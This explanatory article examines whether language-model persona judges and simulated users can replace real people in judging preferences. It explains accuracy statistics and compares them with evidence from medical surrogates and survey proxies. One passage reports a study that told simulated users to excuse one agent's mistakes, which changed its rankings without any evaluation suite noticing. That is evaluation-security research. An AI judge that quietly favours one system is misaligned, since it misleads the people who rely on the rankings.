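# Can simulated persona judges replace real people in preference evaluation?

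## What a stand-in judge is and what it can be asked to replace

A stand-in judge reports which of several options another person would prefer. People have long done this for one another, as when a daughter tells a doctor which treatment her unconscious father would want. Researchers now give the same job to language models, the programs behind chatbots. They use the results to compare AI systems, test systems that adapt to their users, and produce training data.

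Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to tell her manager that she wants to work fewer hours. The chatbot offers her a short script to read aloud and a page that sets out her options with arguments for each. She picks the script. Her husband, a stranger working for a crowdsourcing site and a language model then each guess which answer she picked, and each guess is marked right or wrong. Her husband has watched her handle awkward conversations for twenty years. The stranger and the model are given the same paragraph stating her age, job, education and religion.

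The woman is the *target person*, the real individual whose preference is at issue. Her husband, the stranger and the model are *stand-ins*, meaning anyone or anything that answers for the target person. Older fields have narrower terms for human stand-ins. Survey researchers call someone who answers questions about another person a *proxy*. In medicine, someone who makes or predicts treatment decisions for a patient is a *surrogate*. The language model in the example is a *persona judge*, which receives information about a target person (the persona) and must judge the options as that person would. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the target person through a whole conversation or task, writing her questions and replies, and may judge the outcome afterwards.

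### Whose judgement it is

The woman's own choice is a *first-person judgement*, because she is reporting her own preference. The three guesses are *third-person judgements*. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, make the same distinction for tests of personalised chatbots. First-person evaluation comes from the person the chatbot should suit, and third-person evaluation comes from outsiders who work from a description. The researchers gave 30 American crowd workers and the language model GPT-4 the same prompts, and the workers and the model guessed about equally well.

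A judgement made on someone else's behalf is a guess, however the task is worded. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), outside annotators had to assess a dialogue as if they were the user who had taken part in it. An annotator who follows that instruction faithfully is still guessing, and so is a language model whose prompt begins "You are a 54-year-old nurse".

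Some third-person tasks include no first-person judgement. For *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), annotators chose the answer that an assigned famous person would like more. They were instructed to assume that people like answers that support their known views, and not to dwell on the chance that someone might want to hear the other side. A model that agrees with these annotators agrees with other outsiders, and only the famous person could confirm whether any of them is right.

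### Preference labels and their uses

A *preference label* records that a person, or a stand-in, preferred one option to another. For chatbots, it usually holds the user's question, two answers and a mark showing which answer was preferred. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes common variants, including a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that has no tie. Developers often reduce these grades to a choice of one answer over the other before training. The label only compares the two answers, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

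One use of labels is to compare models. Arena, a public website, shows visitors two answers from unnamed models and asks for a vote. By June 2026 visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. In its basic form the method gives each model a strength, and the chance that a model of strength a beats a model of strength b is

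P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the best-fitting gap a − b is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The formula has no term for the voter, so only the vote totals for each pair of models affect the ranking.

Developers also use labels to train models. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, so developers collect choices and fit a *reward model* to them, which reads an answer and returns a score. They train it to score each chosen answer above the rejected one, commonly using the same equation with the two scores in place of a and b. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs.

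Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the labels for the most popular models. A paid labeller who picks the answer she likes is reporting her own preference. She is also already a kind of stand-in for the people who will later use the chatbot, though nobody has told her anything about them.

### How a persona gets into the prompt

An ordinary language model judge is a model that applies the criteria in its prompt to another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes these judges as cheaper and faster than human graders, and cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. They also have known biases. When they compare two answers, the order can sway them, and they tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

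An ordinary judge does not represent any particular person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) points out that most of these systems are designed to match pooled opinion, and that matching the consensus does not guarantee a match with any one evaluator. A persona judge works the same way, except that its prompt also describes a person. The prompt that Dong and colleagues used is typical. It tells the model to select the answer that the user would most likely prefer, given the profile below, and to state its certainty from 1 to 100. It then gives the profile, the user's question, answer A and answer B. The model replies with a letter and a number. For one of their datasets, the profile listed age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment status, education, marital status and religion. They shuffled the order of the answers and discarded any that the judging model had written, to limit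 the biases just described.

That first slot contains everything the judge is given about the target person, and its contents vary a great deal between studies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompts that list background traits, which describe a type of person, from "digital twins", which draw on one individual's earlier survey answers, interviews or other records. *PERSONAJUDGE* goes further in using individual data, supplying an evaluator's past judgements, traces of how they used the interface, and reasons they gave afterwards.

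### Three different claims

People who say that a simulated judge "works" may mean any of three things:

- **The individual claim:** the stand-in knows what this person chose.
- **The distribution claim:** the stand-in reproduces how a group's answers divide.
- **The ranking claim:** the stand-in puts the options in the order that the group would.

A stand-in that matched every person's choice would satisfy all three. One that makes some mistakes can easily satisfy one and fail another. Suppose 100 people each choose between an answer from model A and an answer from model B, and 60 of them choose A.

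| What the stand-in does | People guessed correctly | Predicted split, A to B | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses A for everyone | 60 | 100 to 0 | A (right) |
| Guesses A for 60 people drawn at random | 52 on average | 60 to 40 | A (right) |
| Gets every B chooser right, but mistakes 20 A choosers for B choosers | 80 | 40 to 60 | B (wrong) |

The random guesser matches the distribution exactly but uses no information about individuals. The stand-in that predicts individuals best is the only one that picks the wrong winner, because all its errors go in the same direction. Individual accuracy therefore can't establish that a ranking is correct unless the direction of the errors is also known, and a correct ranking is weak evidence of accuracy about individuals.

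Real tests show the same separation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) scored six simulated users on 351 real work sessions, in which people and AI agents had built things like web apps and games together. It measured whether each simulator ranked the agents correctly, whether its behaviour matched that of users as a population, and whether it kept to the goals, constraints and manner of the particular user. The simulator that ranked the agents best was not the closest to real users, either as a population or individually. These measures of likeness concern behaviour in a conversation more than choices between answers, but the pattern is what we would expect from the arithmetic above. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in choices, with simulated users that recovered the broad ranking of four models but did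 far worse on individuals.

Experimenters often want to estimate the effect of an intervention instead, such as how far a message shifts opinion. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) covers simulated responses for 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled the real ones was a weak guide to whether the estimated effects were accurate, so the two need to be tested separately.

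### Which use needs which claim

Evaluating personalisation with a stand-in judge requires the individual claim to hold, because a personalised chatbot is supposed to give each user what that user wants, even when most people want something else. If the judge can predict only the popular taste, it will reward a chatbot that gives everyone the popular answer and mark down one that adapts correctly to an unusual user, so its errors will be worst in the cases personalisation exists for.

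Opinion research mostly needs the distribution claim, since a pollster wants to know what share of a group agrees rather than how one respondent would answer. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) separates a group's response proportions from the difference between two groups. If a simulator overstates support for a policy by ten points in each of two countries, both proportions are wrong but the difference between them is right. Even so, in Zerhoudi's test of six models, 63.7% of the group comparisons that could be judged were invalid. Some survey work needs only a ranking. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the simulated respondents only had to rank candidate questions, for instance by average response, before the survey went to real people.

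Comparing models requires the ranking claim. This is the least demanding of the three claims when one model is clearly better, because a judge can get many individuals' preferences wrong and still identify the better model. It becomes demanding when two models are close, or when the judge's errors favour one of them. Zhou and colleagues tested the second case by instructing simulated users to excuse one agent's mistakes and give it warmer feedback. The instruction changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of the three existing evaluation suites they examined detected the manipulation.

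Training data can fall under more than one heading, because the labels have to capture shared taste if the chatbot will serve everybody, but the individual user's taste if it is personalised.

### Why anyone uses a stand-in

The most obvious reason to replace human judges is money. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000, typically delivered over six weeks, and larger projects cost millions. Model-written labels are far cheaper and easier to revise. Academic studies find that synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

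A developer who changes an agent every day cannot recruit a new panel of people every day. Zhou and colleagues also point out that relying on real users makes comparisons hard to repeat. A simulated user can start again from the same opening request as often as the developer likes.

Stand-in judges can also be asked to replace people who cannot answer or whom researchers cannot easily reach. An unconscious patient is the clearest case. Hullman and colleagues list other uses that researchers have proposed for language models, including standing in for elites, small minorities and people in the past, and answering questionnaires too long for a human to finish. In many of these cases, nobody can compare the stand-in's answer with the target person's. Confidence in the stand-in has to come from tests on other people, who could answer, and from an assumption that its accuracy carries over to the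 target person.

### Reporting a fact and reporting a preference

The woman's husband could also say whether she saw a dentist last month. He may have driven her there, and the dentist's records can show whether he is right. Official household surveys accept many proxy answers about events like this. Before she chose the script over the page, there was no such evidence of her preference, so he has to infer it from what he knows of her. The only check is her own answer, which might be different on another day.

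*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders identify another private state, emotion. It compared the emotions writers said they had felt with the labels human readers and language models gave their texts. Both fell well short of matching the writers' reports, though the models almost always did better than the human readers. Human readers who were demographically similar to the writer did better than those who were not.

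A persona judge can appear good at predicting preferences when its task is mainly about facts. In one test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4 had to pick out the reply that a person with a given profile had probably written, and it scored 94.6%. One of the replies tended to reflect the profile openly, much as "I love hiking" fits a profile that mentions outdoor activities, and Dong and colleagues themselves doubt that the test measures personalisation. On survey questions about opinions, where the profile seldom contains the answer, GPT-4 scored 63.5%, against 50% for random guessing. They give the example of predicting a doctor's taste in drinks, where a profile that correctly states the profession gives the judge almost no useful information.

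## How to score a stand-in's accuracy

To score a stand-in, the experimenter collects the target people's own answers, then has the stand-in answer the same questions without seeing those answers. The experimenter compares the two sets of answers item by item, then compares the result with three reference points: random guessing, always giving the most popular answer, and how closely the people match their own first answers when they retake the test.

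### Collecting and hiding the answers

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, ran such a test in a Michigan hospital's emergency department. They recruited 200 patients who had come in for something other than a stroke, each with a surrogate, a relative or friend who might one day have to decide for them. The surrogate left the area while the patient made choices in four imagined stroke scenarios. The surrogate then heard the same scenarios in the same words, made a choice in each, and rated from 0 to 10 how certain they were that the patient had chosen the same.

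As the study describes the interview, a surrogate could have given their own preference and still followed the instructions. Asking "Which did she choose?" would be a cleaner test because it explicitly requests a prediction.

Even when the survey answers are withheld from a language model, the material that describes the person may contain them in another form. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated survey respondents from long interviews with them. A later version of the study screened all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey items. A published experiment may also be in the model's training data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that its simulated people were strongly drawn to the preselected option in a classic experiment but not in a newly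 designed one.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the number of matching answers divided by the number of comparisons. In Bryant and colleagues' first scenario, the choice was between no treatment and tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The 200 pairs answered as follows.

| | Patient chose tPA | Patient chose no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chose tPA | 191 | 4 |
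| Surrogate chose no treatment | 4 | 1 |

The pairs agreed in 191 + 1 = 192 cases, or 96%. But nearly everyone chose the drug, so most pairs would have agreed even if someone had shuffled the surrogates and assigned them to patients at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what the shuffled pairs would reach. Here 195 of the 200 patients chose tPA, and so did 195 of the 200 surrogates, a share of 0.975 in each group. Two random members of the groups would both choose the drug with probability 0.975 × 0.975, and both refuse it with probability 0.025 × 0.025. These add up to 0.951, so

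κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than shuffled pairs, so 0.18 is low.

The *majority baseline* is the accuracy reached by always giving the most common answer, with no knowledge of the individual. Someone who answered "tPA" for every patient would have been right 195 times out of 200, or 97.5%, which is higher than the surrogates' accuracy. Calculated from the published counts, the majority baseline is also higher than the surrogates' accuracy in the other scenarios.

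| Choice | Agreement | Majority baseline | Kappa | Surrogates' mean certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 8.4 |
| tPA or a clot-removal procedure | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 8.0 |
| tPA or a trial with fixed 50:50 assignment | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 7.8 |
| tPA or a trial that favours the treatment doing better | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 7.5 |

Three of the kappas are above zero even though the surrogates did worse than the majority baseline every time. Kappa compares the surrogates' accuracy with what they would get if their same answers were matched to patients at random, and always guessing the majority answer is usually harder to beat than that. The baseline has some benefit of hindsight, since the majority answer comes from the same patients it is scored on. That hardly matters in the first scenario, where anyone would have guessed the popular answer, but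 in the last one a guesser could easily have been wrong. It's safer to work out the majority answer from one group of people and test it on another.

The surrogates' certainty fell as their agreement fell, but far too little. They rated their certainty 7.5 out of 10 in a scenario where their agreement was no better than chance.

Bryant and colleagues object to using kappa to interpret these results. They argue that kappa is low despite high agreement when almost everyone gives the same answer. They prefer a related statistic, Gwet's AC1, which corrects less for chance as one answer becomes more common. The first scenario has an AC1 of 0.96. For a hospital that wants to know how often a surrogate's decision would match the patient's, 96% is the relevant figure. But someone who answered "tPA" for every patient would get an AC1 of 0.97 and a kappa of 0, so AC1 can't show whether surrogates know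 anything about their own patient.

Kappa has a different problem in this scenario because it depends on very few people. Only five patients refused the drug, and surrogates identified one of them. With the same totals, identifying two would have raised kappa to 0.38, and identifying none would have lowered it to −0.03. Five refusals are too few to show how well surrogates recognise a patient who would refuse.

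### Ratings and rankings

When people rate options on a scale, an exact match is too strict a test. Peng and colleagues score each prediction as 1 minus the error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the stand-in predicts 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Even random answers get scores that look high, because they are seldom at the opposite end of the scale from the person's answer.

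Pearson's correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the real ratings. If x is a real rating, y is the prediction, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a stand-in whose ratings are all two points too high can still score 1. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can differ from accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A stand-in given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while one given more information predicts 3 and 5. Both stand-ins are off by one point for each person, but only the second's predictions show who feels less in control.

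Anyone reporting a correlation also needs to say whether it was calculated across people or across questions. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* separates *trait accuracy*, which compares different people on one question, from *profile accuracy*, which compares different questions within one person. Trait accuracy measures whether a stand-in correctly predicts that Ann likes short answers more than Bob does. Profile accuracy measures whether it correctly predicts that Ann likes short answers more than jokes, which may be true of nearly everybody.

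For rankings, Kendall's tau counts pairs. Take every pair of options, count how many the stand-in puts in the right order and how many in the wrong order, and compute

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Suppose users rank four chatbots A, B, C, D and a stand-in ranks them A, C, B, D. Five of the six pairs are right, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That sounds respectable, but a random ordering of four items does at least as well one time in six. With so few items, a single tau is weak evidence. (Where there are ties, a variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator.)

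### What a stand-in scores without knowing the person

For a language model, the most informative baseline is often the same model without the personal information. Peng and colleagues built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people on 164 new outcomes in 19 studies.

| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
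|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A model given the same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| A model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| A model given the person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

With no information about the individual, the model still achieved nearly nine-tenths of the full twins' advantage over random answers. Reporting only the accuracy of 0.748 would have hidden that. The correlations show a clearer benefit from the personal data, though a correlation of 0.20 is still weak.

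In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) ran the same check on personality. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a 60-item questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, Gemma's average error was 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them. The posts reduced GPT-4's average error from 0.58 to 0.50, but its remaining error varied with how open people were. It was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

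The choice of baseline can also make a stand-in look more accurate than it is. Di Cursi and colleagues' main baseline was values drawn at random from the general population's scores. Random draws typically miss by more than a fixed guess at the population average does, so they are easier to beat. Di Cursi and colleagues also reported the fixed guess.

### Why self-consistency is not a ceiling

People don't always agree with themselves. *Self-consistency* is how often the target person's own answers agree when the same preference is measured twice, and it seems unfair to expect a stand-in to predict answers that the person would not repeat. Park and colleagues therefore divide one figure by the other:

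normalised accuracy = stand-in's accuracy / self-consistency

Their interview-based simulations matched 68.85% of people's survey answers, and the people matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, which gives 0.85.

A normalised accuracy of 0.85 is easy to misread as 85% of the way to perfect, because always guessing the more popular answer can also score well. Suppose that people repeat their own choices 80% of the time, 60% of them prefer answer A, and a stand-in is right 66% of the time. The stand-in's normalised accuracy is 66/80, or 0.83, while always guessing A would score 60/80, or 0.75. The stand-in has covered 6 of the 20 percentage points between always guessing A (60%) and matching people's own consistency (80%), which is 30% of the way.

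Self-consistency isn't a strict upper limit either. Imagine someone who, each time you ask, independently chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. The chance that two of their answers match is

p² + (1 − p)².

If a person independently picks A with probability p = 0.9 each time they are asked, they repeat their own answer 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). A stand-in that always says A is right 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90/0.82, or 1.10. The stand-in scores higher because its guess never varies, so only one of the two answers being compared is subject to chance. For p above one half, its advantage is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.75, where the stand-in scores 75% and the person repeats only 62.5% of their own answers.

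If every choice were uncertain to the same degree, self-consistency s would imply a best possible accuracy of

½ × (1 + √(2s − 1)),

which turns 82% back into 90%. Real choices vary. If half of someone's preferences are completely settled and the other half are coin tosses, they repeat 75% of their answers and nobody can predict more than 75%. For two-way choices, then, the true limit lies somewhere between s and the formula, and a single retest can't show where. Memory adds another complication, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it for that reason alone, while people who have changed their minds pull the figure down.

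Correlations have the same feature. The reliability of a set of noisy ratings is the correlation expected between it and a second, equally noisy set. In classical test theory, psychologists' standard account of measurement error, even a perfect predictor's correlation with the ratings is limited to the square root of their reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a reliability of about 0.54 for its human ratings of images, and so limits any model's correlation with them to 0.737. The limit is lower for a judge whose answers change from run to run. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates that lower limit as the square root of the human ratings' reliability multiplied by the judge's.

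Some researchers instead estimate a limit on accuracy from other people's answers. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people judged which of two sentences was more natural, and the majority vote of nine was used to predict the tenth person's answer. This method makes sense for judgements that most speakers share, but for personal taste it gives the majority baseline, which a persona judge is supposed to beat.

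### What a high score is made of

Psychologists ran into the majority problem long before language models. In the early 1950s they were measuring empathy by having one person fill in a questionnaire as another would, then counting the errors. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that became a much-used journal article in 1955, showed that such scores mix several abilities. When a stand-in predicts many people's ratings of many items, each error is the sum of four parts:

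- *Elevation* is the error in the overall level, as when a stand-in's ratings are generally too generous.
- *Differential elevation* is the error in judging which people give higher ratings than others across the board.
- *Stereotype accuracy* is the error in judging which items are generally popular.
- *Differential accuracy* is the error that remains, in judging which people like which items more or less than those general tendencies would suggest.

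All four are errors, despite their names, so smaller is better. If you square each one and average it over all people and items, the four averages add up exactly to the total squared error. A stand-in that only picks the better of two answers can't get the level wrong, but it can still score well just by predicting which answer is more popular.

Cronbach tested this on eight job candidates who had interviewed one another and predicted how their partners would describe the meeting. Their predictions of which statements got higher ratings correlated with the actual ratings at 0.71 on average, but the correlations for telling individuals apart were generally low. Cronbach said that a sample of eight proves little, but later researchers have found the same imbalance.

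His algebra also shows how a stand-in can lose accuracy by using real information about people. Suppose a teacher estimates pupils' IQs. The true scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16, and the estimates correlate with them at 0.40. If the teacher spreads the estimates as widely as the true scores, the average squared error is 307. Giving every pupil the average score would reduce it to 256. The best policy is to shrink the differences between the estimates to 0.40 of their original size, which reduces the error to 215. A persona judge that treats every detail in a profile as decisive also makes the mistake of spreading its estimates too widely.

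Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, which they count as a distortion. It is one if the twins are meant to reproduce the distribution of people's answers. But a stand-in meant to predict individuals should guess near the average when it has only weak information about them.

More recent work on first impressions usually divides accuracy in two. *Normative accuracy* is seeing how a person resembles the average person, and *distinctive accuracy* is seeing how that person differs from the average. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, estimate both with the social accuracy model, a regression fitted across many judges, targets and items. At its core is

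prediction = b₀ + b₁ × (average person's rating) + b₂ × (target's rating − average person's rating) + error.

The slope b₁ measures normative accuracy and b₂ measures distinctive accuracy. The invented ratings below show why we need to measure them separately. The woman who wants to work fewer hours rates five kinds of chatbot answer from 1 to 7, and two stand-ins predict her ratings.

| Kind of answer | Average person | The woman | Stand-in who knows only the average | Stand-in who knows her |
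|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short script | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Step-by-step plan | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Options with arguments | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Background explanation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Questions back to her | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The stand-in that has only the average ratings copies the second column. Its predictions correlate with her ratings at 0.80, miss by 0.8 points on average and get 8 of her 10 pairwise choices right. They contain nothing specific to her, and b₂ is 0. The other stand-in captures that she likes arguments more and plans less than most people do, but it rates everything a point too low. It gets all 10 pairwise choices right and has a b₂ of 1, but it misses by a full point on average, so anyone comparing the two on average error would pick the wrong one.

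Tissera and colleagues caution that normative accuracy doesn't always reflect ignorance of the individual, since a judge may have correctly noticed that this person is typical. They also note that because most people describe themselves favourably, a judge can score well by describing everyone favourably. Persona judges can similarly score well by choosing the better-written answer for every user.

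Current simulations show the pattern Cronbach's analysis would predict. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several models on 17 tasks. Correlations between simulated and real answers were medium to large across questions within one person. Across people on one question, they were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. The models predicted how people in general answer well, but were much worse at predicting how one person differs from another.

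### What an accuracy claim should report

- The number of target people, the number of questions each answered and the number of options per question. A thousand judgements about ten people are evidence about ten people.
- What the stand-in saw, and how the researchers kept the answers out of it.
- Raw agreement with a margin of error, and the full table of counts for each choice, so that readers can compute kappa themselves.
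- The scores for random guessing and for the majority answer, with the majority taken from other people.
- The score of the same model with the personal information removed.
- Self-consistency, with the time between the two sittings, given beside any normalised figure.
- For a correlation, whether it runs across people or across questions.
- Accuracy for the people who departed from the majority, reported separately.
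- The direction of the errors, because errors that favour one option can reverse a ranking.

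## The human benchmark for facts and health: household informants and caregivers

Government surveys have used human stand-ins for decades. Each month, interviewers for the US Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the unemployment rate, try to reach one person in each of about 60,000 households (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *CPS Response Rates*). That person also answers for the rest of the household. A woman might report her own job, the hours her husband worked last week and whether her adult son is looking for work. Her answers about her husband and son are called proxy reports.

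Proxies supply nearly half of the adult interviews in the CPS, according to *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?*, and about a third in the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which tracks households' income and benefits over several years. The SIPP share is lower because interviewers try to question every adult and use a proxy only when someone is absent, unable or unwilling to answer. The Consumer Expenditure Survey, which measures household spending, also relies on one informant per household. Other surveys use few proxies. *A pilot study among older adults of the concordance between their self-reports* notes that proxies gave 5.1% of the interviews in the first round of the Health and Retirement Study in 1992, and that nine in ten of these proxies were spouses.

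### What a survey gains and loses

*Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?* (Triplett, 2010) gives three reasons to accept a proxy's answers. Some people cannot answer for themselves. One interview about a whole household costs less than several. The proxy also sometimes knows more, for example when the person who pays the bills reports on spending or the person who cooks reports on meals.

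The second reason has become more pressing. The CPS response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s in 15 years, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics report to Congress (2026) on modernising the survey, and fieldwork costs keep rising. Without proxy answers, interviewers would have to make many more visits or lose the people who are seldom at home.

Using proxies may introduce errors into the answers. Triplett's data come from a 2008 arts participation survey, attached to the CPS, that covered 18,444 adults, 5,926 of them through a spouse or partner. The partner to be interviewed was chosen at random. The share of adults who had read a book in the past year was 54.3% with the proxy reports and 55.6% without them. The difference was smaller for most activities, such as going to a jazz performance (7.8% with proxy reports and 7.9% without).

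Triplett concludes that the larger sample more than makes up for these differences. That is reasonable for jazz but doubtful for books. If we treat the adults as independent random draws, adding the proxy reports cuts the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) from 0.44 to 0.37 percentage points but moves the estimate by 1.3 points. We can't tell whether this makes the estimate less accurate, because people may exaggerate their own reading or fail to notice their partner's, and nobody keeps a record that would show which.

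### Checks against records

In *Proxy Reports* (2010, first presented in 1990), Moore compared SIPP answers from the mid-1980s with the files of eight benefit programmes in four states. Because the files listed everyone who had received a payment, Moore could detect both benefits that respondents failed to mention and benefits they reported by mistake.

In six of the eight programmes, proxies made fewer mistakes overall than people who answered for themselves, but few people receive any one benefit, so always answering no would also produce few mistakes. Of the 1,671 people with a proxy in the first round of interviews, only 22 had received Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit for poor families, so answering no for everyone would have been right about 99% of the time. The share of recipients was twice as high among people who answered for themselves, so they had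 more benefits to forget.

Moore therefore looked separately at people who had actually received each benefit. These are the shares of recipients whose benefit went unreported in an average month of the first round.

| Programme | Missed by self-respondents | Missed by proxies | Recipients (self, proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFDC | 46.8% | 77.3% | 94, 22 |
| Food stamps | 25.3% | 36.1% | 184, 36 |
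| Unemployment insurance | 41.3% | 54.5% | 151, 68 |
| Workers' compensation | 44.5% | 73.3% | 32, 15 |
| Social security | 5.6% | 9.9% | 1,230, 238 |
| Supplemental Security Income | 26.1% | 24.1% | 90, 29 |
| Veterans' benefits | 17.8% | 17.3% | 107, 42 |
| Civil service retirement | 15.9% | 16.7% | 63, 6 |

Moore concluded that the evidence favoring self-reports over proxy reports was weak, because most of the gaps were not statistically significant and self-respondents also missed so much. But five gaps across the two rounds were significant, and the proxies did worse in all five. The proxy group included only 22 AFDC recipients, so a gap there had to be very large to reach significance. The study is stronger evidence that self-reports are poor than that proxy reports are equally good.

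Moore also looked at conditions that should hurt proxies most, but neither a longer gap between the payment and the interview nor a larger household consistently widened the difference between proxies and self-respondents. Moore's tentative explanation is that hardly anyone searches their memory during such an interview, and that people instead estimate from partial knowledge and rules of thumb, so self-respondents don't use their extra knowledge.

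More recently, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *What leads to measurement errors?*, which linked SIPP households to New York State's payment records for 2007 to 2012. Among households that had received food stamps, 18% failed to report them. After adjusting for other differences, the failure rate was 4.3 percentage points higher in proxy interviews. Among those that had received cash assistance, 46% failed to report it, and the rate was 1.4 points lower in proxy interviews. Neither difference was significant, and Celhay and colleagues conclude that proxy interviews are as accurate as others. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the failure rate for food stamps could be anywhere from one point lower to nearly ten points higher in proxy interviews. Food stamps also feed the whole household, so the proxy has often benefited from them too.

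On health, Berk, Horgan and Meyers (1986) compared a national household survey with information from the respondents' medical providers. They found that proxies did not increase misreporting. Earlier researchers had suspected proxies of leaving things out, because people report more health problems for themselves than proxies report for them. Proxies and people reporting for themselves made about as many errors overall on mental illness, and proxies did better on stigmatized physical conditions.

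The evidence on earnings is more mixed. *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?* matched the 2004 SIPP to workers' tax records. Proxies introduced no substantial bias for married people, but they understated the earnings of single women. One likely reason is that spouses often manage money together, whereas a single woman's proxy may be a parent or flatmate who has never seen her payslip. In Austria, *Differences Between Household Income from Surveys and Registers* found that households with more proxy interviews were more likely to under-report their total income.

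### The selection problem

People who have a proxy differ from people who answer for themselves. Over a year of SIPP interviews, 75% of single people reported their own earnings every time, compared with 38% of married people. *Proxy Responses for Mass Drug Administration Coverage Surveys* found that in surveys of drug distribution in Burkina Faso, Malawi and Uganda, the odds of needing a proxy were 1.89 times as high for men as for women, and adolescents needed one most often. A simple comparison of self-reports with proxy reports therefore mixes differences in how people report with differences in whom they report on.

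Comparing disability rates between adults with a proxy and adults who answer for themselves can be very misleading about proxy accuracy. Beuoy and Goddard (2025), in *Does who responds matter?*, analysed about 134,000 adults in the US National Health Interview Survey. The survey's standard questions classed 54.3% of adults with a proxy as disabled, against 10.3% of those who answered for themselves. But this survey accepts a proxy only when an adult is physically or mentally unable to respond, so we would expect a large difference even if every proxy were perfectly accurate.

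Beuoy and Goddard adjusted for age, general health, employment and other characteristics, which reduced the odds ratio from about 10 (calculated from the published counts) to 4.48. They treat the remaining gap as a possible sign of reporting bias. However, they could not adjust for why each person was unable to answer, and in many cases the reason must have been the disability itself.

The remedy is to choose at random who answers. Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau (2004), in *Perceptions of Disability*, did this in a telephone survey of 1,002 households with at least two members aged 40 or over. One adult in each household said whether they considered themselves to have a disability, and whether they considered another adult there to have one. Two weeks later, interviewers called back and spoke to the same adult in about half the households and to the other adult in the rest.

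In the first round, the answer was yes in 16.2% of self-reports and 15.8% of proxy reports. In the second, it was yes in 17.1% and 12.0%. The second-round difference was significant and in the opposite direction to Beuoy and Goddard's. Lee and colleagues suspect that some households did not follow the random selection in the first round, which may have hidden a gap.

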